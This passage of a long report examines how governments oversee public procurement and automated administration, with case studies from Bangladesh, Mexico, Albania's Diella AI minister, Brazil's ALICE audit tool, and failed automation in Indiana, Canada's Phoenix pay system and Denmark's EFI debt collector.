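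The second study, from February 2025, covered 666,474 purchases by 66 ministries and divisions between 2012 and 2024 (The New Nation, *Only 5pc contractors dominate public procurement TIB Study*). It found that the top 5% of contractors had won 61.31% of the contract value in the ten ministries that spent the most (Views Bangladesh, *TIB study reveals top 5% of contractors awarded 61.31% of e-procurement contract*). In the roads and highways division, the top 1% had 72.9% of the market (The Daily Star).

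These shares do not prove collusion. If five firms each win Tk 1 billion of work on main roads over a decade and 95 small firms each win Tk 30 million of repairs, the top 5% hold 64% of the market without wrongdoing. A better clue is that, according to Transparency International Bangladesh's *E-GP in Bangladesh* (2025), leading contracts may change hands when a ministry or agency gets new leadership, although a small group keeps control of the market overall. A firm's machinery and experience do not change with the minister, so size alone does not easily explain such a switch. The organisation blames an alliance of officials, contractors and politicians.

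The records have two large gaps. *Top 5pc contractors take 26pc govt buy bids* (The Financial Express, 2023) reports that 99% of the tenders on the platform in 2023 were worth less than Tk 250 million, and that most of the biggest purchases bypassed it. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has the most to gain from keeping large contracts off the platform. The platform also records companies but not their owners, so four bidders with the same owner can look like competitors. Dhaka Tribune reports that Transparency International Bangladesh asked the government to bring high-value contracts onto the platform, require firms to disclose their true owners, review joint ventures strictly and monitor market shares regularly.

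The request for regular monitoring suggests that the government was not making much use of the data itself. The most thorough audit of these purchases came from an organisation that can publish its findings but, unlike state auditors, cannot cancel a contract or question an official under oath. Some state auditors have also built tools for this work, such as ALICE, which Brazilian auditors use to screen public tenders. Bangladesh's paper tenders had left nothing comparable to examine, so the platform did increase the capacity for oversight, but only an outside organisation appears to have used much of it.

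### Seventeen days without CompraNet

Transparency International Bangladesh used a platform to monitor the offices and firms that trade on it. Someone also has to keep the platform running, preserve its records and check that its software treats bids as the law requires. A government can be good at monitoring the users and bad at maintaining the platform, or the reverse. Mexico had trouble with its platform in July 2022.

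CompraNet was the website where Mexico published and ran purchases made with federal money. It stopped working on 15 July, and the finance ministry announced its return on 1 August (Pulse News Mexico's *CompraNet Website Back Up and Running* (2022)). Opposition politicians said the unexplained suspension invited corruption.

Hacienda gave a more ordinary explanation. It said CompraNet ran on a type of server that was no longer sold, so the ministry had to wait for equipment, Plaza de Armas' *Afirman que CompraNet volverá en dos semanas* reports. The company Bravo Solution took charge of the fault. Hacienda's *Vuelve a entrar en funcionamiento la plataforma Compranet* (2022) adds that the ministry's administrative staff found suitable storage disks sooner than expected. Bravo Solution's technical support then checked that the system recognised the extra storage before anyone configured the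 rest. This account comes from the ministry responsible for the failure, but old hardware is a common cause and the two statements are consistent.

Hacienda could buy the disks for the repair but relied on its supplier to restart the system, a clear case of vendor dependence. It is unclear whether the ministry ever had technicians who could have done this. Replacing ageing servers, however, takes little specialist knowledge. Someone had to keep a list of the equipment, notice that spare parts were disappearing from the market and get money for new machines.

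While CompraNet was down, every office that used it had to postpone its tenders or run them some other way. On 20 July, five days into the outage, Hacienda published instructions for buyers in the official gazette (Hacienda's *Criterios por suspensión temporal del sistema CompraNet* (2022)). They were addressed to federal ministries and to the states, municipalities and other public bodies that used the platform. Running tenders without the website works only if staff still know how to receive and open bids that way, and it leaves a gap in the records unless someone enters the purchases afterwards.

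Problems with the site's records continued after it returned. Palco Quintanarroense, a Mexican news outlet, reported that a new site, the Plataforma Integral CompraNet, contained only contracts that began in 2024, and that trying to open the documents of earlier contracts produced an error. The missing records covered 1,064,496 contracts from the presidency of Enrique Peña Nieto and 888,958 from that of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, with a combined value of about 4.8 trillion pesos. According to the outlet, this was 1.6 times what the government had spent on its priority social programmes during López Obrador's term.

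Nearly two million contracts over some 11 years is almost 500 a day, so the 17-day outage in 2022 would have affected around 8,000 purchases if activity was evenly spread.

The missing archive mattered more for oversight than the outage did. Everyone noticed the outage, which delayed purchases for two and a half weeks, but a missing archive inconveniences only people who want to look back, such as auditors, journalists and losing bidders. The government may still hold the files, but outsiders cannot open them. Favouritism often shows up only over many years. Bangladesh's pattern of winners emerged from 12 years of records, and nobody could have found it in a database that began in the last of those years.

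### Albania's AI minister

Mexico and Bangladesh left the choice of winner to officials, but Albania's government has talked of letting software choose. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI character, as a member of the cabinet. *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (MercoPress, 2025) reports that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". The appointment appears to be symbolic, since the constitution sets conditions for ministers that software cannot meet, such as citizenship (*Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump).

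Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that answered people's questions on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with OpenAI technology from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025). AKSHI runs e-Albania and much of the state's other digital infrastructure.

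A chatbot that helps someone find a birth certificate has little in common with a system that judges bids for a hospital. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a paper for the think tank European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) concluded that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for tenders, and described the announcement of Diella's role as political communication. AKSHI had not replied to Brojka's questions by May 2026.

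If the government keeps to its own dates, no AI will evaluate an Albanian tender before 2027, two years after Diella's appointment. In July 2026 Rama said that an AI system for tenders would first be tested in 2027 and possibly used from 2028 (Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026)). In September the economy minister set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into the process. In November Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing overseen by Diella, and 24 Ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join.

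Amendments to Albania's procurement law from 2024 permit AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor how firms carry out their contracts. They also allow AI to freeze a tender when a firm complains and unfreeze it depending on the reply to the complaint. Brojka found that the amendments do not specify how the government will choose or monitor such a system, or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

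A learned model also needs examples, and Albania's past tenders are a poor source. If officials secretly favoured certain firms, a model trained on their decisions will favour similar ones, and the results will look impartial. Brojka recommends removing suspicious tenders from the data before training. That requires people who can recognise a rigged tender, and they would probably miss those that officials had hidden well.

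### The agency behind Diella

Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, SPAK, has been investigating tenders at AKSHI itself. It has examined 19 purchases with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a criminal group led by two businessmen worked with senior officials to choose winners in advance and inflate prices. They also allege that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints, and in one case held a businessman captive.

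None of this has been proved. Prosecutors have accused AKSHI's former director and deputy director of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and a court placed both under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, reports that none of the accused had been indicted by August 2026. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and an appeal court later overturned part of that. Both rulings concerned precautions during the investigation, not anyone's guilt. In October the former director was still under investigation but only had to report to prosecutors twice a month (Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*).

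The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, but the allegations do bear on whether AI could clean up procurement. Software can assess only what firms submit. If a frightened competitor withdraws, the software records one fewer bid and has nothing to flag. Automatic unfreezing could make matters worse. An official who knows the firms might wonder why one has suddenly dropped a strong complaint, while a program that acts only on what is in the file would presumably restart the tender. Some of AKSHI's contracts were also classified as state secrets, which puts them out of sight, much like Bangladesh's largest purchases.

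Supporters of automation can answer that officials are hard to inspect too. One specialist in Public Finance's *Machinery of government* points out that nobody can see inside a human decision-maker's "black box" either, and that Diella was partly meant for areas where the government wanted to remove human discretion. The argument has some force, because an auditor can give a model the same bid under two company names and see whether the score changes, but cannot ask an official to forget a bid and judge it again.

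Rama has promised that any interested party will be able to audit the system at every step and review the documents by hand, according to Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*, a government page. For these audits to be meaningful, auditors will also need the exact version of the model that scored a given bid, the instructions it received and permission to run tests. If the system uses a foreign company's model, as Diella does, the supplier would have to keep old versions available. Whatever the outcome of the AKSHI case, an agency that buys the system, runs it and stores its logs should not be the only one able to check it.

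Albania is short of people for this work. Staff at the Public Procurement Agency, which oversees tendering and is separate from AKSHI, receive periodic training that includes AI, but Brojka could not establish whether it covers the use of AI in public administration. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed wanted officials to keep enough expertise to direct the software, so that they would not lose their knowledge through unquestioned automation. Rama has said the project will start by recruiting digital specialists, which could add technical knowledge that the procurement offices lack. The government has also arranged for UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages projects and purchases, to help its central purchasing body (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). That support lasts six months, so it will probably end before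 autumn 2027, when the government hopes to bring AI into its tenders.

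## Brazil: software that screens public tenders for auditors

Albania plans to use AI in awarding contracts, whereas auditors in Brazil wrote software to help them check how contracts are awarded. The software, ALICE (*Analisador de Licitações, Contratos e Editais*, or analyser of tenders, contracts and notices), belongs to CGU, the comptroller that criticised INSS for having so few people behind its automatic decisions. It searches new tender documents for signs that a buyer is overpaying or shutting out competitors, and auditors decide whether the signs point to a real problem.

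Borges, Belga and colleagues, in *ALICE*, put the workload at about 500 tenders a day and CGU's audit staff at about 1,157. If those staff did nothing else, they could spend a little over two person-days on each tender. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022) write in *Alice* that CGU used to examine a tender in advance only if it received a tip or an auditor happened to pick it. Most audits began once the contract was running or had ended, when recovering money required slow and expensive proceedings.

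### Twenty-one ways to shut out a competitor

In 2014 CGU's office in the state of Mato Grosso circulated a list of 21 ways tender documents commonly restrict competition. A few auditors who specialised in IT set out to write a program to detect these restrictions. The documents were on the federal purchasing website, but a captcha, a puzzle that blocks automated downloads, protected them. The planning ministry had no objection to removing it, but Serpro, the state company that ran the site, would have charged for the work and put it in a queue, much as Dataprev did with INSS. So the auditors hired an online service whose workers solved captchas for about 50 US cents per thousand, and one auditor paid the bill personally. They wrote the program on their own computers until CGU gave them access to its development tools.

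They tried it on 140,888 past tenders. They wrote searches for 13 of the 21 restrictions, measured how often each was right on a sample, and set aside the worst ones.

The program then fell out of use. CGU opened it to all auditors in 2015 but let each unit's head decide whether to use it. Some auditors worried that it would steer them towards the wrong tenders, and others worried that compulsory audits left no time for its alerts. Borges and colleagues write that CGU discontinued it in 2016 because of technical and organisational limits. Rocha and colleagues report that CGU found it unused in 2018 and concluded that the technology was adequate but no unit had a duty to act on the results. TCU, the audit court, had received the code in 2016 and was still using it, which supports CGU's conclusion.

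CGU relaunched ALICE with new tests and connected it to its audit management system, so that the most serious alerts now open an audit task automatically.

### What happens to a tender

Each morning ALICE collects new documents from the federal purchasing site, the official gazette and the purchasing sites of two state banks and the oil company Petrobras. Twice a day it runs 37 automated tests on them. It then emails reports to more than 900 users at 312 public bodies, including many of the buyers. Finally, CGU staff audit the riskiest cases and confirm or reject the alerts.

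Some tests look for patterns in the text. Bezerra's *Inteligência Artificial e Licitações* lists examples from TCU's version, such as a clause that requires bidders to have a manufacturer's letter or to keep their specialists on the permanent payroll. These searches take few resources to run, but a buyer can avoid them by wording the same restriction differently.

Other tests check the companies against 46 government databases, including registers of firms barred from public contracts. These tests are precise as long as the registers are, though a barred owner might get through by setting up a new company. The third kind of test compares prices with earlier government purchases, taking account of quantity, place, unit and description. It is the hardest to get right, because two items with the same name may be very different products.

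A committee of procurement specialists, the Comissão Alice, proposes and validates tests. Staff review the results regularly and switch off tests that perform badly, and a group of 158 users exchanges advice and reports problems. These arrangements keep programme knowledge and technical knowledge in the same agency. Borges and colleagues credit the drop in false alarms with raising auditors' trust in the tool. CGU has mostly kept the details of the tests secret so that dishonest buyers cannot evade them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check them.

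According to an article in CGU's *Inovando na Prática* (2026), a change in the law or a new court ruling can affect many tests at once, and updating them by hand is unsustainable. Few teams can write a good test, because auditors don't know the algorithms and programmers don't know the rules. CGU is developing a system called ATENA that would search laws and rulings, draft tests with AI and let auditors try them before ALICE runs them. CGU hopes to cut the time it takes to write a test from weeks to hours. The article acknowledges that AI-drafted tests could be wrong or hard to explain and will need human supervision.

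### A price tool by auditors who could not program

*Inovações na análise de preços do sistema ALICE* describes a tool that Muniz, Montenegro and three other CGU staff built with AI. Most of the five were from the regional office in Rondônia, in the Amazon. They had noticed that auditors worked out market prices in different ways, so the "market price" for a tender depended on who examined it. None of them knew a programming language, so they used AI to produce an Excel workbook that calculates market prices.

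The auditor enters a product's catalogue code, the quantity, the region and the number of months to look back. The workbook fetches earlier government purchases, and the auditor marks each one as comparable or not. The workbook then removes extreme prices and calculates an estimate. With it, some analyses that had taken up to two days took about two hours.

To remove extreme prices, the workbook calculates the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of how far prices typically lie from the mean. It drops every price more than one standard deviation from the mean, then repeats the process once. Muniz and colleagues illustrate this with nine prices: R$10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 50 and 90.

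| Stage | Prices | Mean | Standard deviation | Range kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 9 | R$27.11 | R$24.95 | R$2.16 to R$52.06 | R$90 |
| Second pass | 8 | R$19.25 | R$12.00 | R$7.25 to R$31.25 | R$50 |
| Estimate | 7 | R$14.86 | R$3.23 | | |

The standard deviation of the remaining seven prices is 21.7% of their mean. Under a TCU ruling, prices count as reasonably uniform if this figure is 25% or less, so the workbook uses the mean, R$14.86. If the figure were higher than 25%, the workbook would use the median, the middle price.

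The method discards a lot of good data, even when its result looks sensible. If prices follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 32% of them lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The first pass removes these even if nothing is wrong with them. The second pass uses the smaller standard deviation of the remaining prices and removes more, leaving about 41% of the original prices. If an auditor starts with just the seven ordinary prices from the example, the two passes drop R$10, 12, 18 and 20, and the estimate of R$14.67 is based on three purchases.

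The estimate barely moves in this case because the method cuts both ends equally. Real prices often include a long tail of expensive purchases, some of them legitimate. With such prices, the method would cut more from the top and make the market look cheaper than it is. Trimming also weakens the 25% check, because the workbook removes the most extreme prices before applying it. Normally distributed prices with a standard deviation of 50% of the mean would have one of about 15% after two rounds of trimming, and the check would accept them as uniform.

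A common alternative measures the spread of the middle half of the prices and drops only those more than one and a half times that spread above or below the middle half. With Excel's standard way of finding the middle half, this drops R$50 and R$90 from the nine prices but none of the seven ordinary ones, and gives the same R$14.86. TCU's newer software offers this method among several, according to *ALICE360* by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues.

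Muniz and colleagues also made a prototype that would raise an alert in ALICE whenever a buyer's estimate exceeded the calculated market price. The prototype allows no margin for ordinary variation. Four of the seven ordinary prices are above the calculated price of R$14.86, and an estimate of R$15 would trigger an alert over 14 centavos. The team could test the prototype only on closed tenders, because no public data feed covers live ones, and asked CGU's IT staff to develop it further.

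None of these problems is a programming error. Muniz and colleagues published the formula, so anyone who knows some statistics can find its weaknesses. Errors in the code are harder for its makers to find. An auditor would probably notice the absurd result if the workbook confused the price of a box of 100 tablets with the price of one tablet, but perhaps nobody would notice if it silently skipped every tenth purchase. People who cannot program can still compare the workbook's output with cases they have worked out by hand, and they can ask an AI model to suggest more cases. But somebody with technical knowledge should read the code before it is used to choose which tenders auditors look at. CGU has such people, and they can take over the workbook more easily because it is written in Excel's built-in programming language.

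The workbook still improves oversight. The people who knew what was wrong with the price checks could build a fix without waiting for a supplier, and they kept control over deciding which purchases are comparable.

### Eight days instead of 400

Borges and colleagues report that an audit based on an alert can take as little as eight days, against an average of about 400 for a conventional audit. The two are different kinds of work, and the alert-based audit is short because it covers one set of documents and has to end before the bidding. Souto (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial em Auditoria de Licitações*, describes the eight days. Staff choose the risky tenders on the first day, and an auditor examines each one from the second to the fifth. They meet the buyer on the sixth day and send a preliminary report on the seventh, and the bidding takes place on the eighth. The main benefit is that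 the buyer can still correct the tender.

CGU began 206 of these preventive audits in 2024, according to Jornal Panorama Minas. They covered purchases worth R$25.57 billion, and the completed ones saved R$257 million, or about 1% of that value. According to Nova Lei Licitação, which also relays CGU's figures, one tender priced half-litre bottles of water at R$147.65 each. A federal hospital in Rio de Janeiro suspended a R$16.7 million purchase of aprons after auditors found a possible overcharge of R$10.9 million. ALICE had screened 19,904 purchases by bodies that CGU audits, so about one in a hundred led to a preventive audit.

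The totals are hard to compare. The article on ATENA credits ALICE with R$1.2 billion in benefits for 2024, nearly five times the R$257 million. CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* says that building ALICE into the federal purchasing system contributed to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion. Rocha and colleagues count the full value of tenders suspended or cancelled between 2019 and June 2022, R$9.7 billion, but a buyer who cancels a tender and runs a better one later still spends most of the money. All these figures come from CGU staff, and none of them shows what would have happened without the software. Some buyers might have corrected their tenders anyway, for example after a losing firm complained.

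### Three alerts in four

In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, CGU auditors Dantas and Martins measured false alarms among the 17 alerts that auditors had examined in 2021 at three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies. Thirteen of the alerts (76%) were unfounded, including ones about light bulbs and lift maintenance.

The sample was small, and Dantas and Martins chose the companies because the data were easy to get. Even a random sample of 17 would be consistent with a true rate from about 53% to 90%. One tender appears twice, and counting it once would give 12 out of 16. State-owned companies follow a different procurement law from ministries, and Dantas and Martins thought the tests suited these companies poorly, so the rate elsewhere may have been lower. CGU has changed its tests since then.

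A tool can be worth using even if three in four of its alerts are false. One auditor normally checked an alert within seven working days. If that were full-time work, the 13 false alarms would have taken at most 91 working days, or a little over R$100,000 in salary. The valid alerts led to R$18.4 million in recorded savings, although R$16.5 million of that came from a single data centre tender. The remaining R$1.9 million would still have covered the salary cost.

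The results look much better after auditors have chosen which alerts to pursue. Souto cites a study of 38 tenders that CGU examined between December 2018 and November 2019, all but five of which had irregularities. But neither figure measures how many bad tenders ALICE misses. Finding that out would require reading a sample of tenders that raised no alert. Souto found few studies of ALICE, and the review relies heavily on articles by staff of the two audit bodies.

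### What the audit court found

TCU adapted the code it received in 2016, and in 2019 began sharing its version with state and municipal audit courts. TCU's experience supports the claim that the tool helps auditors act early. The master's dissertation *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção* (Menezes, 2021) examined the tenders in which TCU's version had found irregularities from 2017 to 2020, and put the improper spending avoided at a total of R$291 million. Few officials were held responsible for fraud or corruption, partly because buyers who received a warning usually corrected or cancelled the tender.

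The financial benefits at TCU are as uncertain as those at CGU. Rocha and colleagues cite an article by TCU insiders that counts R$3.8 billion in benefits for 2019 alone, 13 times what Menezes found for all four years. Bezerra quotes TCU's own report, which puts savings at about R$670 million in 2023. TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação* reports that in an exercise that ended in February 2023, TCU used the tool to follow 95 IT tenders worth more than R$6 billion and sent 42 messages, though that count doesn't show how many alerts were right.

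TCU has since built a separate price-checking system, Alice 360. TCU retired the first version, which relied on fixed rules, because every new pattern required a change to the code. The second version uses generative AI. According to TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation for other audit institutions, one AI agent sorts purchases into categories, a second compares similar items, and a third proposes improvements every week. A person must approve any change to the categories. One TCU team completed four investigations in three hours, up from one previously.

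Mendonça and colleagues asked auditors to check whether the items the system retrieved were really similar. In a limited sample, the auditors confirmed 94.1% of the system's matches. That is a good result for the search, but the test did not measure how many overpricing alerts were correct. The system returns "inconclusive" when it finds fewer than three comparable purchases, a useful safeguard against estimates based on one or two odd prices.

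The presentation gives an overall success rate of 70–75% and argues that greater accuracy would cost more than it was worth. It gives the same figure for the step that reads scanned documents, so it is unclear what the overall rate measures. Feedback from the eight pilot organisations was still informal, and TCU was only starting to build a form for rating the results. Each organisation pays an outside company for access to the AI models. TCU's auditors can still test what the system produces, but the supplier could change or withdraw a model, which could not happen with the old rules.

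### Fewer auditors, more alerts

CGU's workforce fell by 28% between 2012 and 2020, from 2,884 to 2,060, because people left and the agency held no recruitment competition, not because ALICE drove out its experts. Much of that decline happened while auditors were hardly using the tool. ALICE gave those who remained a new way to find suspicious tenders.

Software cannot fully make up for the missing people. In 2021 ALICE raised 4,528 alerts about bodies that CGU audits, and Rocha and colleagues found a recorded human analysis for only 646 of them, or 14%. Auditors may have settled others by phone or email. Requiring an auditor to confirm each alert protects buyers from false accusations, but it does not ensure that anyone looks at the alert. Rocha and colleagues list avoided hiring costs among ALICE's advantages. A finance ministry might well see them as an advantage too, but further staff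 cuts would leave even more alerts unread.

ALICE's tests also depend on what auditors learn from reading tenders. Auditors who read only flagged tenders are unlikely to come across a trick that no test covers yet. If they also read 250 randomly chosen unflagged tenders each year, about half a day's worth, they could give the committee ideas for new tests.

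## Indiana, Canada and Denmark: staff cuts and failed automation

Brazil's comptroller lost staff for reasons unrelated to its software. But in Indiana, Canada and Denmark, governments expected new software to take over work done by experienced staff, and the software failed in all three places. These cases are therefore the most direct test of whether automation weakens a government's own capacity.

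### Indiana's call centre

In 2006 the US state of Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract for IBM to automate and privatise the processing of claims for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Previously, career caseworkers interviewed applicants in person. Under the new system, applicants entered their own details online or rang a free number, arranged a follow-up interview and faxed their documents. Newly hired staff at a central call centre took complicated calls without the experience to judge them, and could not keep up with indexing millions of pages of documents. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, retells the story from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* as a warning to American governments that turn to AI as they lose staff, as federal agencies have done since 2025.

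Refusals rose by 50%. IBM blamed its problems on outside events, including the recession and severe floods (Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*). A recession could account for some of the extra refusals. A state that always refuses a quarter of applications will refuse 50% more if applications rise from 100,000 to 150,000. The recession does less to explain why call-centre staff did not know the rules.

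Indiana then lost more of its experienced staff, because the state employees who had kept their jobs had to correct the errors, and many burned out and left. Counting only the jobs lost at the start would leave out these departures.

Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009, less than three years in, and the two sides sued each other the next year. In 2012 a trial judge, David Dreyer, rejected the state's claim for $125 million and found that it owed IBM $52 million. He blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract*, 2012). The state's Supreme Court reversed his main finding in 2016, holding that IBM's breaches, taken together, were material (Justia's *State v. Int’l Bus. Machines Corp*). In 2019 it upheld damages of $128 million, less nearly $50 million in fees that the state still owed IBM (Insurance Journal's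 *Indiana Court*, 2019).

The courts had to decide whether IBM broke its contract, not whether Indiana could have managed without its caseworkers. The state had moved on to an approach called "Hybrid", and one Supreme Court justice dissented in part over whether this was the same as the "Modernization" that IBM had promised (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019).

### 460 advisers for 184,000 employees

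Canada's federal departments used to run their own payrolls. About 2,000 pay advisers in 101 departments and agencies entered changes such as promotions and parental leave, answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Even before the government reformed payroll, the 40-year-old pay system was failing and several departments had high turnover among advisers, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) by Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge of pay.

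In 2009 the government set out to replace the software and to move the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 those departments had cut about 1,200 adviser posts, and the centre had 460 advisers and 90 support staff. The other 55 departments kept their advisers, who numbered about 800.

Most of the C$70 million that the government hoped to save each year depended on each pay adviser handling far more employees. Advisers looked after 184 employees on average before the reform, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The pay department expected that number to rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and to at least 400 with the new software. At 400 each, 460 advisers would be just enough for the 184,000 employees of the 46 departments.

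In July 2015 each adviser in Miramichi was handling the files of about 150 employees. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, and the auditors attributed the low figure largely to a lack of training and experience. At that rate, the 184,000 employees would have needed about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of posts the government had cut. The executives in charge knew about the shortfall but hired nobody, and then doubled the centre's workload by transferring the remaining files.

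The centre was still using the old software at that point, so the shortfall came from the loss of experienced staff. Unprocessed pay requests more than doubled in the year before the new software's launch, although part of the increase came from departments that were still transferring their files.

### Phoenix goes live

The new software, Phoenix, was a commercial payroll product that IBM helped adapt to more than 80,000 government pay rules. Departments switched to it in February and April 2016.

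| Date | Unprocessed requests at the pay centre | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 | 41,774 | Miramichi finishes hiring |
| 31 January 2016 | 95,589 | Last month before Phoenix |
| 30 April 2016 | 206,223 | All departments on Phoenix |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | Fourteen months later |

On 19 April 2017, about 51% of employees had an error in their pay, up from 30% a year earlier. By June the government owed 51,000 employees C$228 million, and 59,000 others owed it C$295 million.

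Some of the causes were simple. Phoenix relied on departments to enter changes as they happened, but many entered them afterwards. Entering certain data while the system was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of it for about five of every ten working days. About a quarter of unprocessed requests involved acting pay, the extra money employees get for standing in for a superior, which Phoenix could not process automatically until March 2017.

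The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. It first blamed staff for entering data wrongly. IBM and the department had written some 200 custom programs to handle the pay rules and connect Phoenix with other systems, and any of these could contain mistakes. The department began to analyse them in March 2017 and had finished six by June. Pay advisers often had to resubmit requests without knowing why Phoenix had rejected them.

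### A budget of C$155 million

The 2018 audit focused mainly on management. In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and cut back testing. Of 111 functions the auditors checked, 30 were missing at launch. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

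A pilot in one department would have revealed many of the defects, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because the system already had too many defects and there was no time to reschedule. In February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments with simple pay and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch. A week before the first departments switched, they told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready. All the information the deputy minister received about the project came from them. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called this "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

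### Hiring people back

By mid-2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 people to work on pay problems, more than the 1,200 posts it had cut. It expected to spend C$540 million over three years. By the department's own count, unprocessed requests kept growing until January 2018, when they peaked at more than 600,000. In March 2026 there were still 206,000.

The department's counts have tended to be lower than the auditors'. In 2017 the auditors' total was 29% higher because the department left out several kinds of request. *Modernizing the Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026) reports 233,653 overdue requests at the end of September 2025, compared with 186,000 on the department's dashboard a week earlier. When deciding whether a request is overdue, the department doesn't count time spent waiting for documents or checking its own work,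 which may explain part of the gap.

Pay is much more accurate than it was in 2017. The department puts accuracy at 98.4% at the end of 2025, while the auditors report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Both figures can be true because, if 1.6% of payments contain an error and the errors fall at random, about a third of employees would have at least one in a year of 26 payments.

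The expected savings have not appeared. In 2025–26 the government budgeted C$318.4 million for the pay centre and its advisers, more than four times what the whole reform was supposed to save each year (Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025)). The total cost may become harder to follow. According to the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, the Treasury Board recommended in autumn 2026 that the government stop publishing the costs of Phoenix (*Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*).

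### An assistant that learned from the advisers

The department has also given some of the backlog to AI. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’* reported in June 2025 that pay advisers had spent a year training a virtual agent to clear 160,000 cases in 15 months. A later version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* describes the goal as building automation for 160,000 cases and puts progress at 9% in spring 2026. A separate target, to eliminate 102,600 cases more than a year old, was 72% complete.

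Staff appear to have done most of the work, according to monthly figures. Between April 2025 and March 2026 they processed about 1.14 million requests by hand, while automation of all kinds handled about 346,000. The automated share fell from 27% in the first three months to 21% in the last three. Unprocessed requests still fell from 327,000 to 206,000, partly because fewer new ones arrived. The assistant may do more as it improves, but the government had to rebuild its workforce of pay advisers before it had anyone to train the assistant.

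A commercial system called Dayforce will replace Phoenix. The preliminary cost estimate is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding departments' own switching costs. The first three organisations are due to move in 2027–28, and in January 2026 the department brought the final deadline forward from 2034 to March 2031. The auditors warned that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test the system and clear the backlog. The government has also been slow to simplify the pay rules, and is paying for extensions so that Dayforce can handle the existing ones.

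### Denmark's debt collector

Danish municipalities, the police and the state railway pass debts they cannot collect to the state. The tax authority, SKAT, wanted software to do much of the collecting. Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem ("a common collection system"), or EFI, would calculate what a debtor could afford, impose payment plans and deduct money from wages. SKAT started the project in 2006 and switched on the first part in September 2013, according to *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* and a follow-up note, both from the national audit office, Rigsrevisionen.

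It is unclear how many collectors SKAT cut before the software arrived. In 2012–13 the tax minister told a committee of the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, that the planned efficiencies had not happened because EFI was late. That doesn't fit well with SKAT having already dismissed the collectors EFI was supposed to replace. But DTS, a union of tax staff, describes dismissals in debt collection, as well as overtime, stress and long uncertainty over EFI, so the minister may have meant only some of the planned savings.

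Debts expire if the creditor does not act on them in time, and because of EFI about DKK 1.3 billion expired by accident in 2014 (DKNyt). EFI's collection from some debtors may also have been unlawful. In September 2015 a legal review, the Folketinget's *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter* (2015), found errors in the wage deductions, the forced payment plans and the calculation of what people could afford. A draft report by the consultancy Accenture concluded that EFI and a related system had fundamental faults that could never be repaired (DKNyt).

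The government suspended all automatic collection that month and decided to shut EFI down (Folketinget's *REU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 656*). Two months later, parliament's public accounts auditors criticised the tax ministry for supervising SKAT less closely than the risks required, although the ministry had earlier recognised that more supervision was needed (remarks in Rigsrevisionen's *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om Skatteministeriets økonomistyring*, 2015).

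Stopping EFI took two years, and the clean-up was still going on eleven years later. In June 2026 the government announced that it would write off about 6.3 million small, faulty debts worth DKK 775 million, or about DKK 123 each (B.T.'s *Staten dropper at indkræve små gældsposter for 775 millioner* (2026)). The write-off would clear some 70% of the faulty entries. In November the government said it would repay people and companies who might have paid debts they did not owe (B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026)).

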